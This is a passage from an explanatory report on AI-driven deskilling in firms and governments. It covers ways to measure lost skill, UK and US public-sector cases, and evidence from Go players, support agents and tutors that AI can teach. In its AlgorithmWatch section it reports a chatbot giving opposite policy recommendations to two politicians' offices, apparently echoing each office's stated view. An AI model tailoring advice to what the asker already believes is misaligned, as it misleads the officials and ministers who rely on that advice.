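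A clinic that does 200 colonoscopies every three months would need about a year of data on each side of the comparison. With only three months on each side, it would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the fall. If some doctors decline more than others, the clinic would need even more data. A single doctor who does 300 a year would need nearly three years on each side, and by then the patients, equipment and colleagues would probably have changed as well.

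Many offices would find such a decline even harder to detect. In the earlier example of an agency whose reviewers came to catch half as many of the advisor's errors, the share of wrong decisions rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. By the same formula, the agency would have to check about 1,940 decisions in each period to detect this rise. It could instead test the reviewers directly by giving them cases that contain errors it already knows about.

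| What the organisation measures | Before | After | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies in which the doctor finds an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | about 820 |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 0.4% | 1.2% | about 1,940 |
| Known errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% | 20 to 30 |
| Known errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 70% | about 290 |

The third row gives a range because the formula is less accurate for small numbers. The saving is very large when ability falls sharply, but detecting a modest decline still takes hundreds of known errors. A small team could not detect a drop from 80% to 70% in one round of tests, though it could combine several rounds. The errors also have to be spread across the team, because giving thirty errors to one reviewer would measure only that reviewer's performance.

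### Planting known errors

Airport security already works this way. Real weapons are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener's record of finding them would be a poor measure of skill. Many countries therefore require a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to the X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how it works. A screener who spots a fake threat learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below the standard must take more training.

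A benefits agency could do the same by inserting a few wrong recommendations into its reviewers' queue. For example, it could leave a claimant's second job out of the advisor's calculation and see whether the reviewer checks the calculation against the payslips. Someone would have to intercept any planted errors the reviewers missed, so that the test caused no wrong decisions.

The planted errors would need to be realistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that some projected images look artificial, which could make the system less effective. Reviewers might likewise learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The agency could reduce this risk by drawing on mistakes the advisor had made and changing the selection often.

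Planted errors may also change the performance they are meant to measure. Researchers have tested whether fake threats make screeners better at finding rare real ones. If they do, the test itself improves safety. But reviewers who know about the planted errors may work more carefully than usual, and their scores would then overstate how many errors a less closely watched team would catch.

A low score may reflect automation bias rather than lost skill, so the agency should test the same reviewer on similar cases without the advisor before drawing a conclusion.

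### Tests without the AI

A timed test without the AI measures unaided performance directly. With the advisor switched off, staff work through cases whose correct answers the organisation already knows. Speed matters because the organisation may need these people to take over during an outage, and a caseworker who gets every case right but takes three times as long as before would not be much help.

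The organisation should run the first test before it starts using the advisor. AccComp had no such baseline, so nobody could say afterwards how much skill its accountants had lost. Later tests should use new cases of the same difficulty, announced at short notice if the organisation wants to know what people can do without revising first. Cash and colleagues list how often people need refresher training as an open question, so there is no well-established interval for testing either.

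They also expect people to lose mainly the particular skills they hand over to AI, rather than basic abilities such as working memory. A general aptitude test would therefore be of little use. The test has to cover the task itself, including the steps that the software does without showing them to the user. At AccComp, an exam on calculating depreciation could have missed the most serious gap, which was that nobody knew the differences had to be allocated. Asking an accountant to produce a finished tax report from a client's raw records might have exposed it.

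### Auditing the team

An average test score can hide how few people have a skill. An organisation can find out who has it by listing the steps of an important task and recording who can do each one unaided. At AccComp, much of the current knowledge about fixed assets depended on the key user. A list with one name beside most of the steps would have shown what knowledge the firm would lose if that person resigned.

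Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs in the three parts of attentive work, because skill itself is hard to measure. A manager can ask where a figure came from, how the rules have changed this year, and when someone last found a mistake in the software's output. These questions take little effort to ask, and the head of AccComp's unit learned a good deal from the first. But skilled people can be careless and attentive people can be mistaken, so the answers can give a manager reason to test people's skills but can't replace the tests.

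Records of how people use the software might also help. In an experiment described by INSEAD Knowledge, students who could get AI help on demand learned less and practised less. The researchers therefore recommended tracking engagement alongside performance. An agency could count how often its reviewers open the original documents before they approve a recommendation. A fall from 90% of cases to 30% would deserve attention, although staff may open documents without reading them, and those who know about the count can easily raise it.

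### A dependency index

Šucha proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can do without AI and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. He calls this gap a dependency index and says that almost no institution records it. Senior managers and auditors could follow this single figure over time, as they do with a budget.

The gap alone can be misleading, however. Suppose staff get 95% of cases right without the advisor and 98% with it, a gap of three points. If the supplier improves the advisor and the assisted figure rises to 99.5%, the gap grows to 4.5 points, though nobody has lost any skill. If the advisor gets worse while the staff also lose skill, the gap can stay the same even though both have declined. An institution should therefore report both figures and compare unaided performance with earlier unaided performance.

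The institution also has to decide what "without AI" means. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha argues that many AI systems that seem harmless individually can have a cumulative effect, as pollutants do. An official may do well in a test with the benefits advisor switched off because a second AI tool still summarises the claimant's letters and a third finds the relevant rules. Her score would show how the office would cope if one supplier's system failed. To learn how the office would cope if all three failed, the institution would have to switch them all off.

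## What is different when the organisation is a government?

A government can lose an ability in the same way as AccComp, the firm whose accountants forgot how to manage fixed assets, but more people depend on a government. It has to give reasons for its decisions, serve citizens who can't switch to another provider, act in emergencies, and judge what it buys with public money. There is little direct evidence that AI has deskilled officials, because governments have mostly measured how much time AI saves. The nearest precedent is governments' long use of management consultants, whose advice can also displace knowledge inside an organisation.

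### Duties that most firms don't have

A benefits agency that refuses a claim normally has to tell the claimant its reasons, and may have to defend them before a tribunal, whereas a shop can stop selling a product without explaining why. In Britain, ministers also have to answer for officials' decisions. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), a lecture by the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, describes the Carltona principle. This principle, from a 1943 court case, treats an official's decision as the minister's own. A minister is therefore responsible for thousands of decisions she has never seen, and relies on officials being able to explain them.

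Giving reasons also keeps officials in practice. *Government is a messy job* (Monge, 2026) points out that understanding a case helps an official explain a decision, and that having to justify the decision improves her understanding of the case. The duty to give reasons may therefore protect a government against deskilling if officials work out the reasons themselves. If the advisor drafts the refusal letter as well as the recommendation, the official gets no practice, even though the claimant receives much the same letter.

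AccComp learned of its problem partly because clients complained. A dissatisfied client could have hired another accountant, and other firms still knew how to do the work, but there is no second tax office. Citizens can appeal, which gives an agency some information about its mistakes, but people who don't realise they have been underpaid won't appeal.

A firm with too much work can usually turn some away, but a government has to act in an emergency, often under new rules. Suppose the agency in the earlier example, which decides 10,000 cases a year, gets 2,000 claims in one week after a flood, under a relief scheme announced that Monday. Nobody has updated its advisor, so the advisor is right about only 90% of the claims. It would make 200 wrong recommendations that week, as many as in an ordinary year. Reviewers who caught 40% of them would miss 120, and they would probably catch a smaller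 share with ten times the usual number of files to read.

Governments also need enough knowledge to be good customers. US federal agencies outsource most of their IT work, and Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, warns that they tend to let suppliers define the problem as well, which benefits the suppliers. When agencies first moved to cloud computing, many became tied to a single supplier. To judge an AI advisor for benefit claims, an agency needs people who can decide claims correctly without it, but using the advisor may weaken that skill.

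### Consultants as a precedent

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments become less capable the more they rely on consultancies. Organisations learn by doing, so if a consultancy designs a new grant scheme for a department, the consultancy's staff learn from the work and take much of that knowledge to their next client. The department learns less than if it had designed the scheme itself, which makes it more likely to need consultants again and less able to judge their advice. The consultancy profits from this dependence and loses little if the scheme fails.

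Theodore Agnew, then a British minister, made a similar complaint, in effect about never-skilling, in a leaked letter in 2020. He wrote that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service because its brightest people miss the chance to work on the hardest problems.

In one of the few statistical tests, *The Management Consultancy Effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) found that English hospital trusts that used management consultants tended to use more of them later, and that this was associated with lower efficiency. The pattern fits Mazzucato and Collington's argument, but a badly run hospital might keep hiring consultants because its problems persist. The study also measured spending and efficiency, not what the hospitals' managers could do unaided.

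Defenders of consultants reply that consultants fill gaps that already existed. A department may need a specialist in bridge finance only once in ten years, too rarely to justify a permanent post, and it may be unable to match private salaries. This is a good argument for hiring someone for a rare task, but it is less convincing when a department buys the same kind of advice every year, because by then it could have trained someone. Both explanations can be true if consultants first fill a gap and then remove the pressure to close it.

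AI advice could make the problem better or worse than consultancy does. A consultancy sends a large bill, which gives managers a regular reason to ask whether they still need it. An AI advisor costs little per question and is always available, so officials can use it for small tasks that no department would have outsourced. But consultants often take over a whole project, while an official working with an AI can keep control of the work and do the difficult parts herself.

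### What twenty thousand British officials were asked

The British government ran one of the largest public trials of AI assistants in late 2024. For three months, 20,000 staff at twelve public bodies had access to Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). The best-known result is that Copilot saved staff an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

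That average comes from people's own estimates. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey by choosing from ranges such as "more than an hour". The researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting the top range as 60 minutes. People who liked the assistant may have been more likely to reply. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear time saving.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, reached somewhat different conclusions. It gave staff 1,000 licences and asked users to keep diaries of what they did with the assistant. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, report that the assistant saved time on drafting and summarising but none on scheduling or making presentations. In the cross-government survey, users estimated savings of 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling and 19 minutes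 on presentations. The difference could reflect the kind of work people did, but it is a reason to be cautious about the overall figure.

Neither the surveys nor the diaries could show whether anyone lost skill. The closest result is that 63% of respondents to the large survey thought their productivity would fall without the assistant. That could mean they had come to depend on it, but people would say the same of any useful tool. Some also worried about depending on AI for work that involves critical thinking and creativity.

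A later trial could test this fairly cheaply. The organisers could choose at random which volunteers get the assistant first, and have everyone write a short briefing without AI at the beginning and the end. Assessors who didn't know who had used the assistant would mark the briefings. Three months may be too short for experienced staff to lose much, so the comparison would be more informative for new recruits.

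Officials may need to keep their judgement most for policy advice, and so far the assistant seems to have done less of this than of other work. Policy teams in the large trial found that it struggled with nuance and conflicting sources, and the business department expected it to be less useful for policy and legal staff. But both evaluations used the 2024 version of Copilot, and later systems are much more capable.

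### Tasks and jobs in Whitehall

In March 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a principle for the British state: nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI or other digital technology can do better, faster and to the same standard (reported in Pinsent Masons' *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’*). Monge reports that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same week that the number of civil servants would fall.

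Applying the principle means judging a task by its output and ignoring what a junior official learns by doing it. A manager could argue that training is a separate task, which AI can't do for her, but then someone has to set aside time for it.

Since then, policy has moved further towards using AI. In October 2026 the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). A government policy paper published that summer contained measures expected to make the civil service "smaller and more strategic", according to *Romeo* (Dunton, 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, has complained that ministers promised a plan for the future workforce but have not produced one, leaving decisions about skills without direction.

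The Department for Business and Trade shows how hard it is to separate the effects of AI from those of cuts. Its international trade advisers helped small firms to export. Newman (2026), in *Technology cannot replace trust*, writes that an "AI-enabled" restructuring will leave England with only a skeleton staff of these advisers, and that the department is losing institutional knowledge. Newman is a former adviser who is now an officer of the FDA, a civil servants' union, so he knows the work but is also a party to the dispute.

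The Department for Business and Trade began cutting staff before most of the technology arrived. In September 2025 two unions wrote to the department about plans to cut its worldwide staff by 20% by April 2027 and its business group by 38% by March 2026 (Bectu, *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts*, 2025). Two months later the department launched a chatbot for exporters. That same week, a minister told Parliament that reductions in export teams would continue through 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2025). The timing suggests that the department wanted to save money and used AI to help it manage with fewer people.

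Whatever the reason, the department loses the advisers' knowledge when they leave. If the chatbot gets a customs rule wrong, fewer people in the department will be able to recognise the mistake or take over the chatbot's work. This is a loss of institutional capacity even if no individual adviser is less skilled than before. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which replaced the old department in July 2026, has also built a tool that helps the remaining advisers find potential exporters.

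### US agencies before and after the cuts of 2025

The US government reduced its workforce much faster. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) puts the loss from firings and resignations at about 250,000 employees. Scott Kupor, who heads the federal Office of Personnel Management, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left that year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of 249,000.

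The administration wanted agencies to use more AI, but the cuts removed some of the people who could have helped them do it. The previous administration had started a hiring drive for AI specialists in late 2023, and many recruits were still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. The government also closed 18F, a small unit that built digital services for other agencies. Brookings argues that the new fixed-term posts for technologists won't fill the gap, partly because permanent staff who dislike a change can wait for the newcomers to leave.

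AI didn't cause this loss of the ability to judge and manage technology. But the loss makes any later deskilling more dangerous, since an agency with few specialists is less likely to notice when an advisor is wrong.

*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) found a quite different pattern before the cuts, using federal employment records from early 2019 to late 2024. It used an index that scores each occupation by how far AI could in principle do or assist with its tasks, and averaged the scores across each agency's staff. When an agency's average rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, its share of routine jobs fell by about 1.4 percentage points and its share of expert jobs rose by about 1.5.

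The score for each occupation never changes, so an agency's average can change only when its mix of staff does. Suppose an agency of 1,000 people replaces 20 warehouse workers with 20 analysts, whose occupation has a higher score. Its average rises, its routine share falls by two percentage points and its expert share rises by the same amount, even if nobody there has ever used AI. A shift like this therefore doesn't show that AI replaces clerks and creates work for experts. Pieroni and Rossello Roig accept that their study tracks the composition of the workforce and can't show what AI caused.

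The shift towards experts is mildly reassuring about institutional capacity, because agencies were not losing professional staff relative to clerical staff. The association was stronger for professionals with at least ten years' service. These staff are best able to check an AI advisor, but counting them gives little evidence of whether anyone is learning to succeed them. The routine category also combines clerical and manual jobs, so a fall in it does not necessarily mean fewer posts where future experts could start.

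### How a chatbot frames a minister's options

An official can keep all her skills and still be poorly advised. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small experiments by AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms. Its researchers wrote prompts like those they expected from officials, changed details such as the politician addressed, and compared the answers.

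In one test, a model answered invented emails about regulating AI from the offices of two German politicians. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, favoured strong regulation with "medium confidence". The reply to Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, favoured caution about regulation, also with medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the opinions in the emails also differed. Esken's office supported strong rules, while Merz's was worried about the burden on companies, so the model may have been agreeing with the opinion rather than responding to the name. Either would be a problem for governments, because officials often know what their minister thinks and may include it in the question.

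In another test, only the source of an argument for nuclear power changed. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it came from a foundation that opposes nuclear power, because the foundation seemed unlikely to hold that view. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

Other changes of this kind made no difference. The tests did not measure how often such reversals happen, and they concern the quality of advice, not the loss of skill. They do show that checking an answer for factual errors isn't enough, since both replies about AI regulation could have been free of false statements. An official who knows the research on regulation would be more likely to notice what a reply had left out than one who had learned the subject from chatbot summaries. If several officials put similar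 questions to the same model, their minister may mistake their agreement for independent judgement.

Outsiders can learn little about how often government officials use chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked to see the prompts he had written as minister, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role.

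### Few governments seem to be checking

In LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, five master's students of public administration looked at how central banks, regulators and other public bodies prepare their staff for AI, and discussed some of their ideas with a small group of Bank of England staff. They found many courses and competency frameworks that help people use AI safely, but few bodies that appeared to monitor whether existing skills were decaying. The students don't say how many bodies they examined or how they chose them, so their finding is an informed impression, though it agrees with Šucha's remark that almost no institution keeps a dependency index.

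*Whitehall's AI playbook* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the Department for Business and Trade combined specialist training in AI skills with the launch of a new tool called Ask DBT. This training may help staff question the tool's answers, but the department can't tell from it whether staff could still do the work without the tool.

Governments also reorganise themselves often, which makes slow changes hard to track. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an in-house AI tool that staff tried between December 2024 and March 2025. The government had replaced the department by the time the evaluation came out in September 2026. A study of deskilling would need to compare the same kind of staff doing the same work over several years, and few ministries stay unchanged for that long.

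### Capacity that governments never had

Many public bodies are so short of staff that losing skill to AI is not their main worry. A small council may have no ecologist, so a planning officer has to interpret a sixty-page wildlife survey without expert help. Having an AI explain the survey to her doesn't deprive an ecologist of practice. In the British trial, one participant valued Copilot for its summaries of unfamiliar technical subjects. Understaffing also harms people through long waits and rushed decisions, and a council that refused AI to protect its skills would prolong that harm.

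Governments could gain a lot from AI. Monge cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that generative AI could support activities that take up about 41% of working time in the UK public sector. That is an upper limit on where AI might help, and the time saved would be much less. Monge also thinks AI may already be technically able to process benefit claims, but the law still requires an official to answer for each decision. Whether the law should always require this is a separate question.

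In *What the Cabinet Secretary’s new Frontier Teams will need*, Tom Loosemore (2026), who worked at the Government Digital Service in its early days, gives a small example of what AI can add. He used it to build a website that brings together bin collection days from the UK's 361 councils, each of which publishes them in its own way. No single council had much reason to do this.

The AI worked from the government's public library of page designs and code, which specialists had developed over years of research into what people find easy to use. The site was quick to build because an institution had already done this slow work and recorded it. Loosemore recommends that departments form small, highly expert teams, and advises them against spending a new £50 million AI fund piecemeal on chatbots and licences.

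The council without an ecologist would still have trouble knowing when the AI had misread a survey. It is better off than before in most cases, but it has no fallback and can't judge what it is buying. Twenty councils could fix this by sharing one ecologist, who would check a sample of the AI's readings each month and handle the surveys that looked strange.

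## Can AI assistance leave people more capable than before?

AI has made some people better at their work, and they kept at least part of the gain without it. The best evidence comes from customer-support agents and professional players of the board game Go. Some AI tutors also taught well, and the stronger doctors at a Japanese colonoscopy centre got better at finding growths without AI. But most of the recent experiments that took the AI away found little or no benefit afterwards, and the support agents and Go players had advantages that policy advisers seldom have.

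### When the assistant went down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions for a company that sells business software. Most work in the Philippines and chat by text with owners of small American firms. A chat takes about 40 minutes, mostly spent diagnosing the problem. An AI assistant suggested replies, and the agent decided what to send. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so its suggestions passed their methods on to the other agents.

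"Generative AI at Work" found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled agents improved the most, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. These figures can't show whether the agents learned anything, because their performance was measured while they had the assistant.

The AI assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, as in September 2020, when an engineer crashed it during a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared customer support agents' chats during these outages with their chats from before they had the assistant, and found that the outage chats were 15% to 25% shorter. The gain grew the longer agents had used the assistant. After one month, they were hardly faster during outages than they had been before getting it, but after three months they were clearly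 faster.

Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month became faster during outages. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions did not, even after long access and just as much ordinary experience. This suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from three more months in the job. The evidence is not conclusive, because agents who take advice may be quicker learners anyway.

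The agents who followed the AI most learned most, which is surprising because people who used a chatbot mainly to get answers to fraction problems did worse afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned from customers' reactions to replies they would not have tried themselves. Copying the answer to a fraction problem teaches someone very little, but an agent who sends a suggested question and sees it uncover the fault has learned a useful question. The agents also still did much of the work, adopting only 38% of the suggestions on average.

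The outage evidence has several weaknesses. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers knew only how long each chat lasted, not whether it solved the problem. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, a smaller drop than during outages. Taken literally, this would mean that agents were faster without the assistant, so the chats during outages may have been unusual. Agents went back to using the assistant within hours, so nobody knows how long their skill would have lasted without it.

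The best agents gained little from the assistant. They solved a slightly smaller share of problems with it and their customers were slightly less satisfied, yet they followed its advice more and more. Their growing reliance could eventually hurt the whole firm, because the developers train the assistant on these agents' chats, which would contain less original work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern, with customers' ratings rising for the weakest agents and falling for the strongest. It left long-term learning and deskilling to later research.

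### Measuring a move in Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals now train with similar programs but aren't allowed to use them in matches, so every official match tests how well they play unaided.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each one, they had a program far stronger than any human choose its own move, then estimate the player's chance of winning after either move:

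*decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance after the player's move)*

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97. The average score barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo won in 2016 and similar programs became available in 2017.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier records, and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departs from the records at move 10 scores 50. After the programs arrived, players departed from known sequences earlier. Their novel moves also improved, from an average of 0.61 points worse than comparable familiar moves to only 0.09 points worse.

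The novelty was mostly in small variations within existing openings. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined more than 118,000 games played since 1600 and found that AI disturbed the pattern of opening moves only briefly, with a peak in 2018, and produced no new families of openings. Players in the 1930s changed the opening far more. AI could still have increased the number of new sequences, because even a small variation within an old opening counts as one.

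### Copied moves or better judgement?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the 40% of moves that matched the program's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's best move, at which point a memorised sequence would no longer have helped. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of games were unlike any earlier game by move 21.

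Memorised moves therefore can't explain the whole improvement. They may explain some of it, because familiar patterns in one corner of the board recur in otherwise new games.

Players' judgement improved in only part of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that Korean professionals improved in the first 50 moves but not in moves 51 to 140, where they were furthest behind the program. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that before a superhuman program became public, the average move in the first 30 lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 30%. Younger players improved more than older ones, by 0.20 percentage points over the first 30 moves but only 0.05 over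 the first 180.

Go openings recur, so players can study them in advance. In the middle of the game, several fights affect one another and the position is new. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found that professionals since 2016 have left more of the board unsettled at once, as Go programs do. But they still make more errors as the fights accumulate. The shift toward leaving more of the board unsettled began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't be its only cause.

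All these measures use a program to judge the quality of play, so a player could score better by imitating the program without winning more often. Results against human opponents suggest that some of the gain was real. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players before the program's release and 58.5% afterwards. The increase was 2.4 percentage points after adjusting for other factors.

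There is also fairly good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Korean professionals who could not use the programs during military service did not improve, and neither did players after the release of an earlier program that was weaker than the best humans. AlphaGo's games had little effect, but players improved greatly once they had their own programs, which showed the chance of winning after any move and the likely replies.

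Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. But the benefit may have come from fast feedback, since the programs let a player try her own move and immediately see how much it hurt her position, but did not explain their choices in words.

An AI practice partner can help people improve even if it isn't superhuman. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that early chess computers helped players who had few people to practise with. Choi and colleagues note that only players weaker than the computer benefited. An agency with too few experienced reviewers to train its newcomers might get some help from an AI practice partner too.

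### Tutors with an advisor of their own

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that advised human tutors as they taught maths by text chat to children from poorer communities in the southern United States. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. The researchers randomly assigned 388 tutors to have the tool and 395 to work without it for about seven weeks.

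Pupils had to pass a short test before moving to the next topic. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't have it. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave vague encouragement. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. It had no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, but pupils kept changing tutors, so most had little contact with it.

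Wang and colleagues write that the tool builds tutors' skills, but they never tested the tutors without it and leave the question of what tutors retain to future work. In one calculation, they assume that nothing carries over. They estimate that a tutor who used the tool in a session raised the pupil's chance of passing by 14 points. They divided the average gain of 4 points by the share of sessions in which tutors used the tool, roughly three in ten. The result is correct only if having the tool made no difference in the other sessions. If tutors had learned to ask better questions by themselves, some of the gain would have come from those sessions.

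A later trial could settle this by switching the tool off in the last two weeks for a random half of the tutors using it, and comparing their pupils with those of tutors who never had it.

In a British trial, human tutors supervised an AI that wrote messages, and they approved the vast majority of them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that one tutor came to feel disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. This reaction shows that the tutor liked the help, but it is little evidence of how well the tutor could teach without it.

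### Other tests without the AI

In the most encouraging recent experiment, people had to find the root cause of a problem in a task resembling office work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that those who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and that less-educated participants did modestly better. But the questions were about the same problem and the participants' own answers to it, so people with a better answer in front of them might do better without having learned to solve a new problem.

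In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game in which they tried to hold as many discs as possible. Those who played with AI finished with 27 discs on average, compared with 22 for those without it. When the AI group later played alone, they had no reliable advantage, though they thought they had done better. Those who scored highest with the AI tended to score lower without it.

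Longer exposure doesn't guarantee learning either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a several-week study in which AI improved people's accuracy while they used it. Their accuracy before they got help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after it declined from week to week. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, calls the workplace evidence mixed and cites the customer-support outages as the positive case. None of these studies tested government officials.

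### What the successes have in common

Go players and support agents found out quickly whether they had done well. A Go program rates a move immediately, and an agent can usually tell within the same chat whether a suggestion worked. Before the agents had the AI assistant, their main coaching was a weekly meeting about a few selected chats, where managers often told them to be faster without saying how.

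They also had a clear standard of success, dealt with many similar cases, took every action themselves and had reasons to improve. Go players must compete alone, and managers at the software company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of an agent's pay. The accountants at AccComp, who left the calculations to their software, had almost none of these conditions.

These conditions are probably not enough. People in the disc game made every move and could see the score, but did not play better alone afterwards. They may have needed more time, since the support agents showed little gain after one month. Nobody has varied the conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

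### Would it work for policy advice?

| | Professional Go | Customer support | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people learn how they did | At once, from the program | Usually within the chat | Often years later, if ever |
| Standard of success | Winning the game | A solved problem and a satisfied customer | Often disputed |
| Similar cases | Thousands of positions | Dozens a week | Perhaps a few a year |
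| What the person does | Makes every move | Sends every reply | May write the advice or only approve it |

A government can meet the last condition by having officials write the advice themselves. It has much less control over the others. An official who recommends a housing subsidy may wait five years to see what happens to rents, and still be unable to separate the subsidy's effect from that of interest rates. By then she may have moved to another job.

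Some of her work does give quick feedback. She can forecast next quarter's claims and compare the forecast with the result, or check whether a study supports the sentence that cites it. An AI could plausibly help her improve at these tasks, as it helped the support agents. The hardest part of policy advice is weighing many effects that depend on one another. That is more like the middle of a Go game, where even professionals with instant feedback improved little.

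An official could ask an AI to rate her advice and get an answer in seconds. Go players can trust such ratings because they can test them by winning games, but she has no similar test. A chatbot that AlgorithmWatch questioned about regulating AI gave opposite recommendations to two politicians' offices. If she learned to write whatever the AI rated highly, she could learn its errors and might not find out for years.

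## How can an advisor be built to keep its users thinking?

The designer of an AI advisor decides when its advice appears, how much it reveals and what the user must do before seeing it. Experiments show that these choices affect how closely people examine advice and how much of a task they hand over to the AI. Far fewer experiments tested people afterwards without the AI. Two of these, one on choosing exercises and one on fractions, found that a better design improved unaided performance, but in both the final test took place in the same session as the practice.

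### One flood wall, two advisors

Suppose an official has to recommend how to protect a riverside town. In any year there is a 2% chance of a serious flood, which would cause £40 million of damage. A wall would cost £18 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. Storing floodwater on farmland upstream would cost £9 million and cut it to 1%. Over fifty years, counting future damage at its full value, the wall would prevent 50 × 1.5% × £40 million, or £30 million of damage, and the storage would prevent £20 million. Subtracting the costs leaves a net benefit of £12 million for the wall and £11 million for the storage, so the wall comes out ahead.

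This calculation leaves out a village downstream. The wall would push more water towards it, adding £50,000 a year of expected damage, or £2.5 million over fifty years. That lowers the wall's net benefit to £9.5 million and makes the storage the better choice.

One kind of advisor drafts the memo, which recommends the wall and doesn't mention the village. The official reads four clear pages, checks the multiplication, softens a sentence about the farmers, and signs. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice that the memo leaves out the village.

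Another kind of advisor shows her nothing until she has entered her own recommendation, her reasons and what would change her mind. She reads the engineers' reports, compares the options and chooses the wall, also forgetting the village. The advisor then asks where the water will go if it can't enter the town, and sets out the best case for storage. She returns to the river survey, finds the village and rewrites her memo.

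A drafting advisor and a testing advisor give the official different practice, regardless of which is more accurate. A good drafting advisor might have included the village while a poor testing advisor missed it.

| Part of the work | Advisor drafts the memo | Advisor tests her view |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reports | Only if she chooses to | Practised |
| Comparing the options | Not practised | Practised |
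| Noticing what is missing | Only if she looks for it | Partly practised, because the advisor points to the gap |
| Judging the advisor's claims | Practised on a finished memo | Practised on one criticism at a time |
| Writing the reasons | Editing only | Practised |

If the advisor always finds the gaps in a user's case, the user may stop looking for them. The advisor could reduce this risk by asking the user to name the weakest point in the case before it replies.

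### Judgment before advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to start from it and skip framing the problem themselves. Nguyen, in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, argues that a trainee doctor who always begins with an AI's list of diagnoses never practises making their own. Nguyen proposes that the doctor reason first, the AI challenge that reasoning, and the doctor make the final decision.

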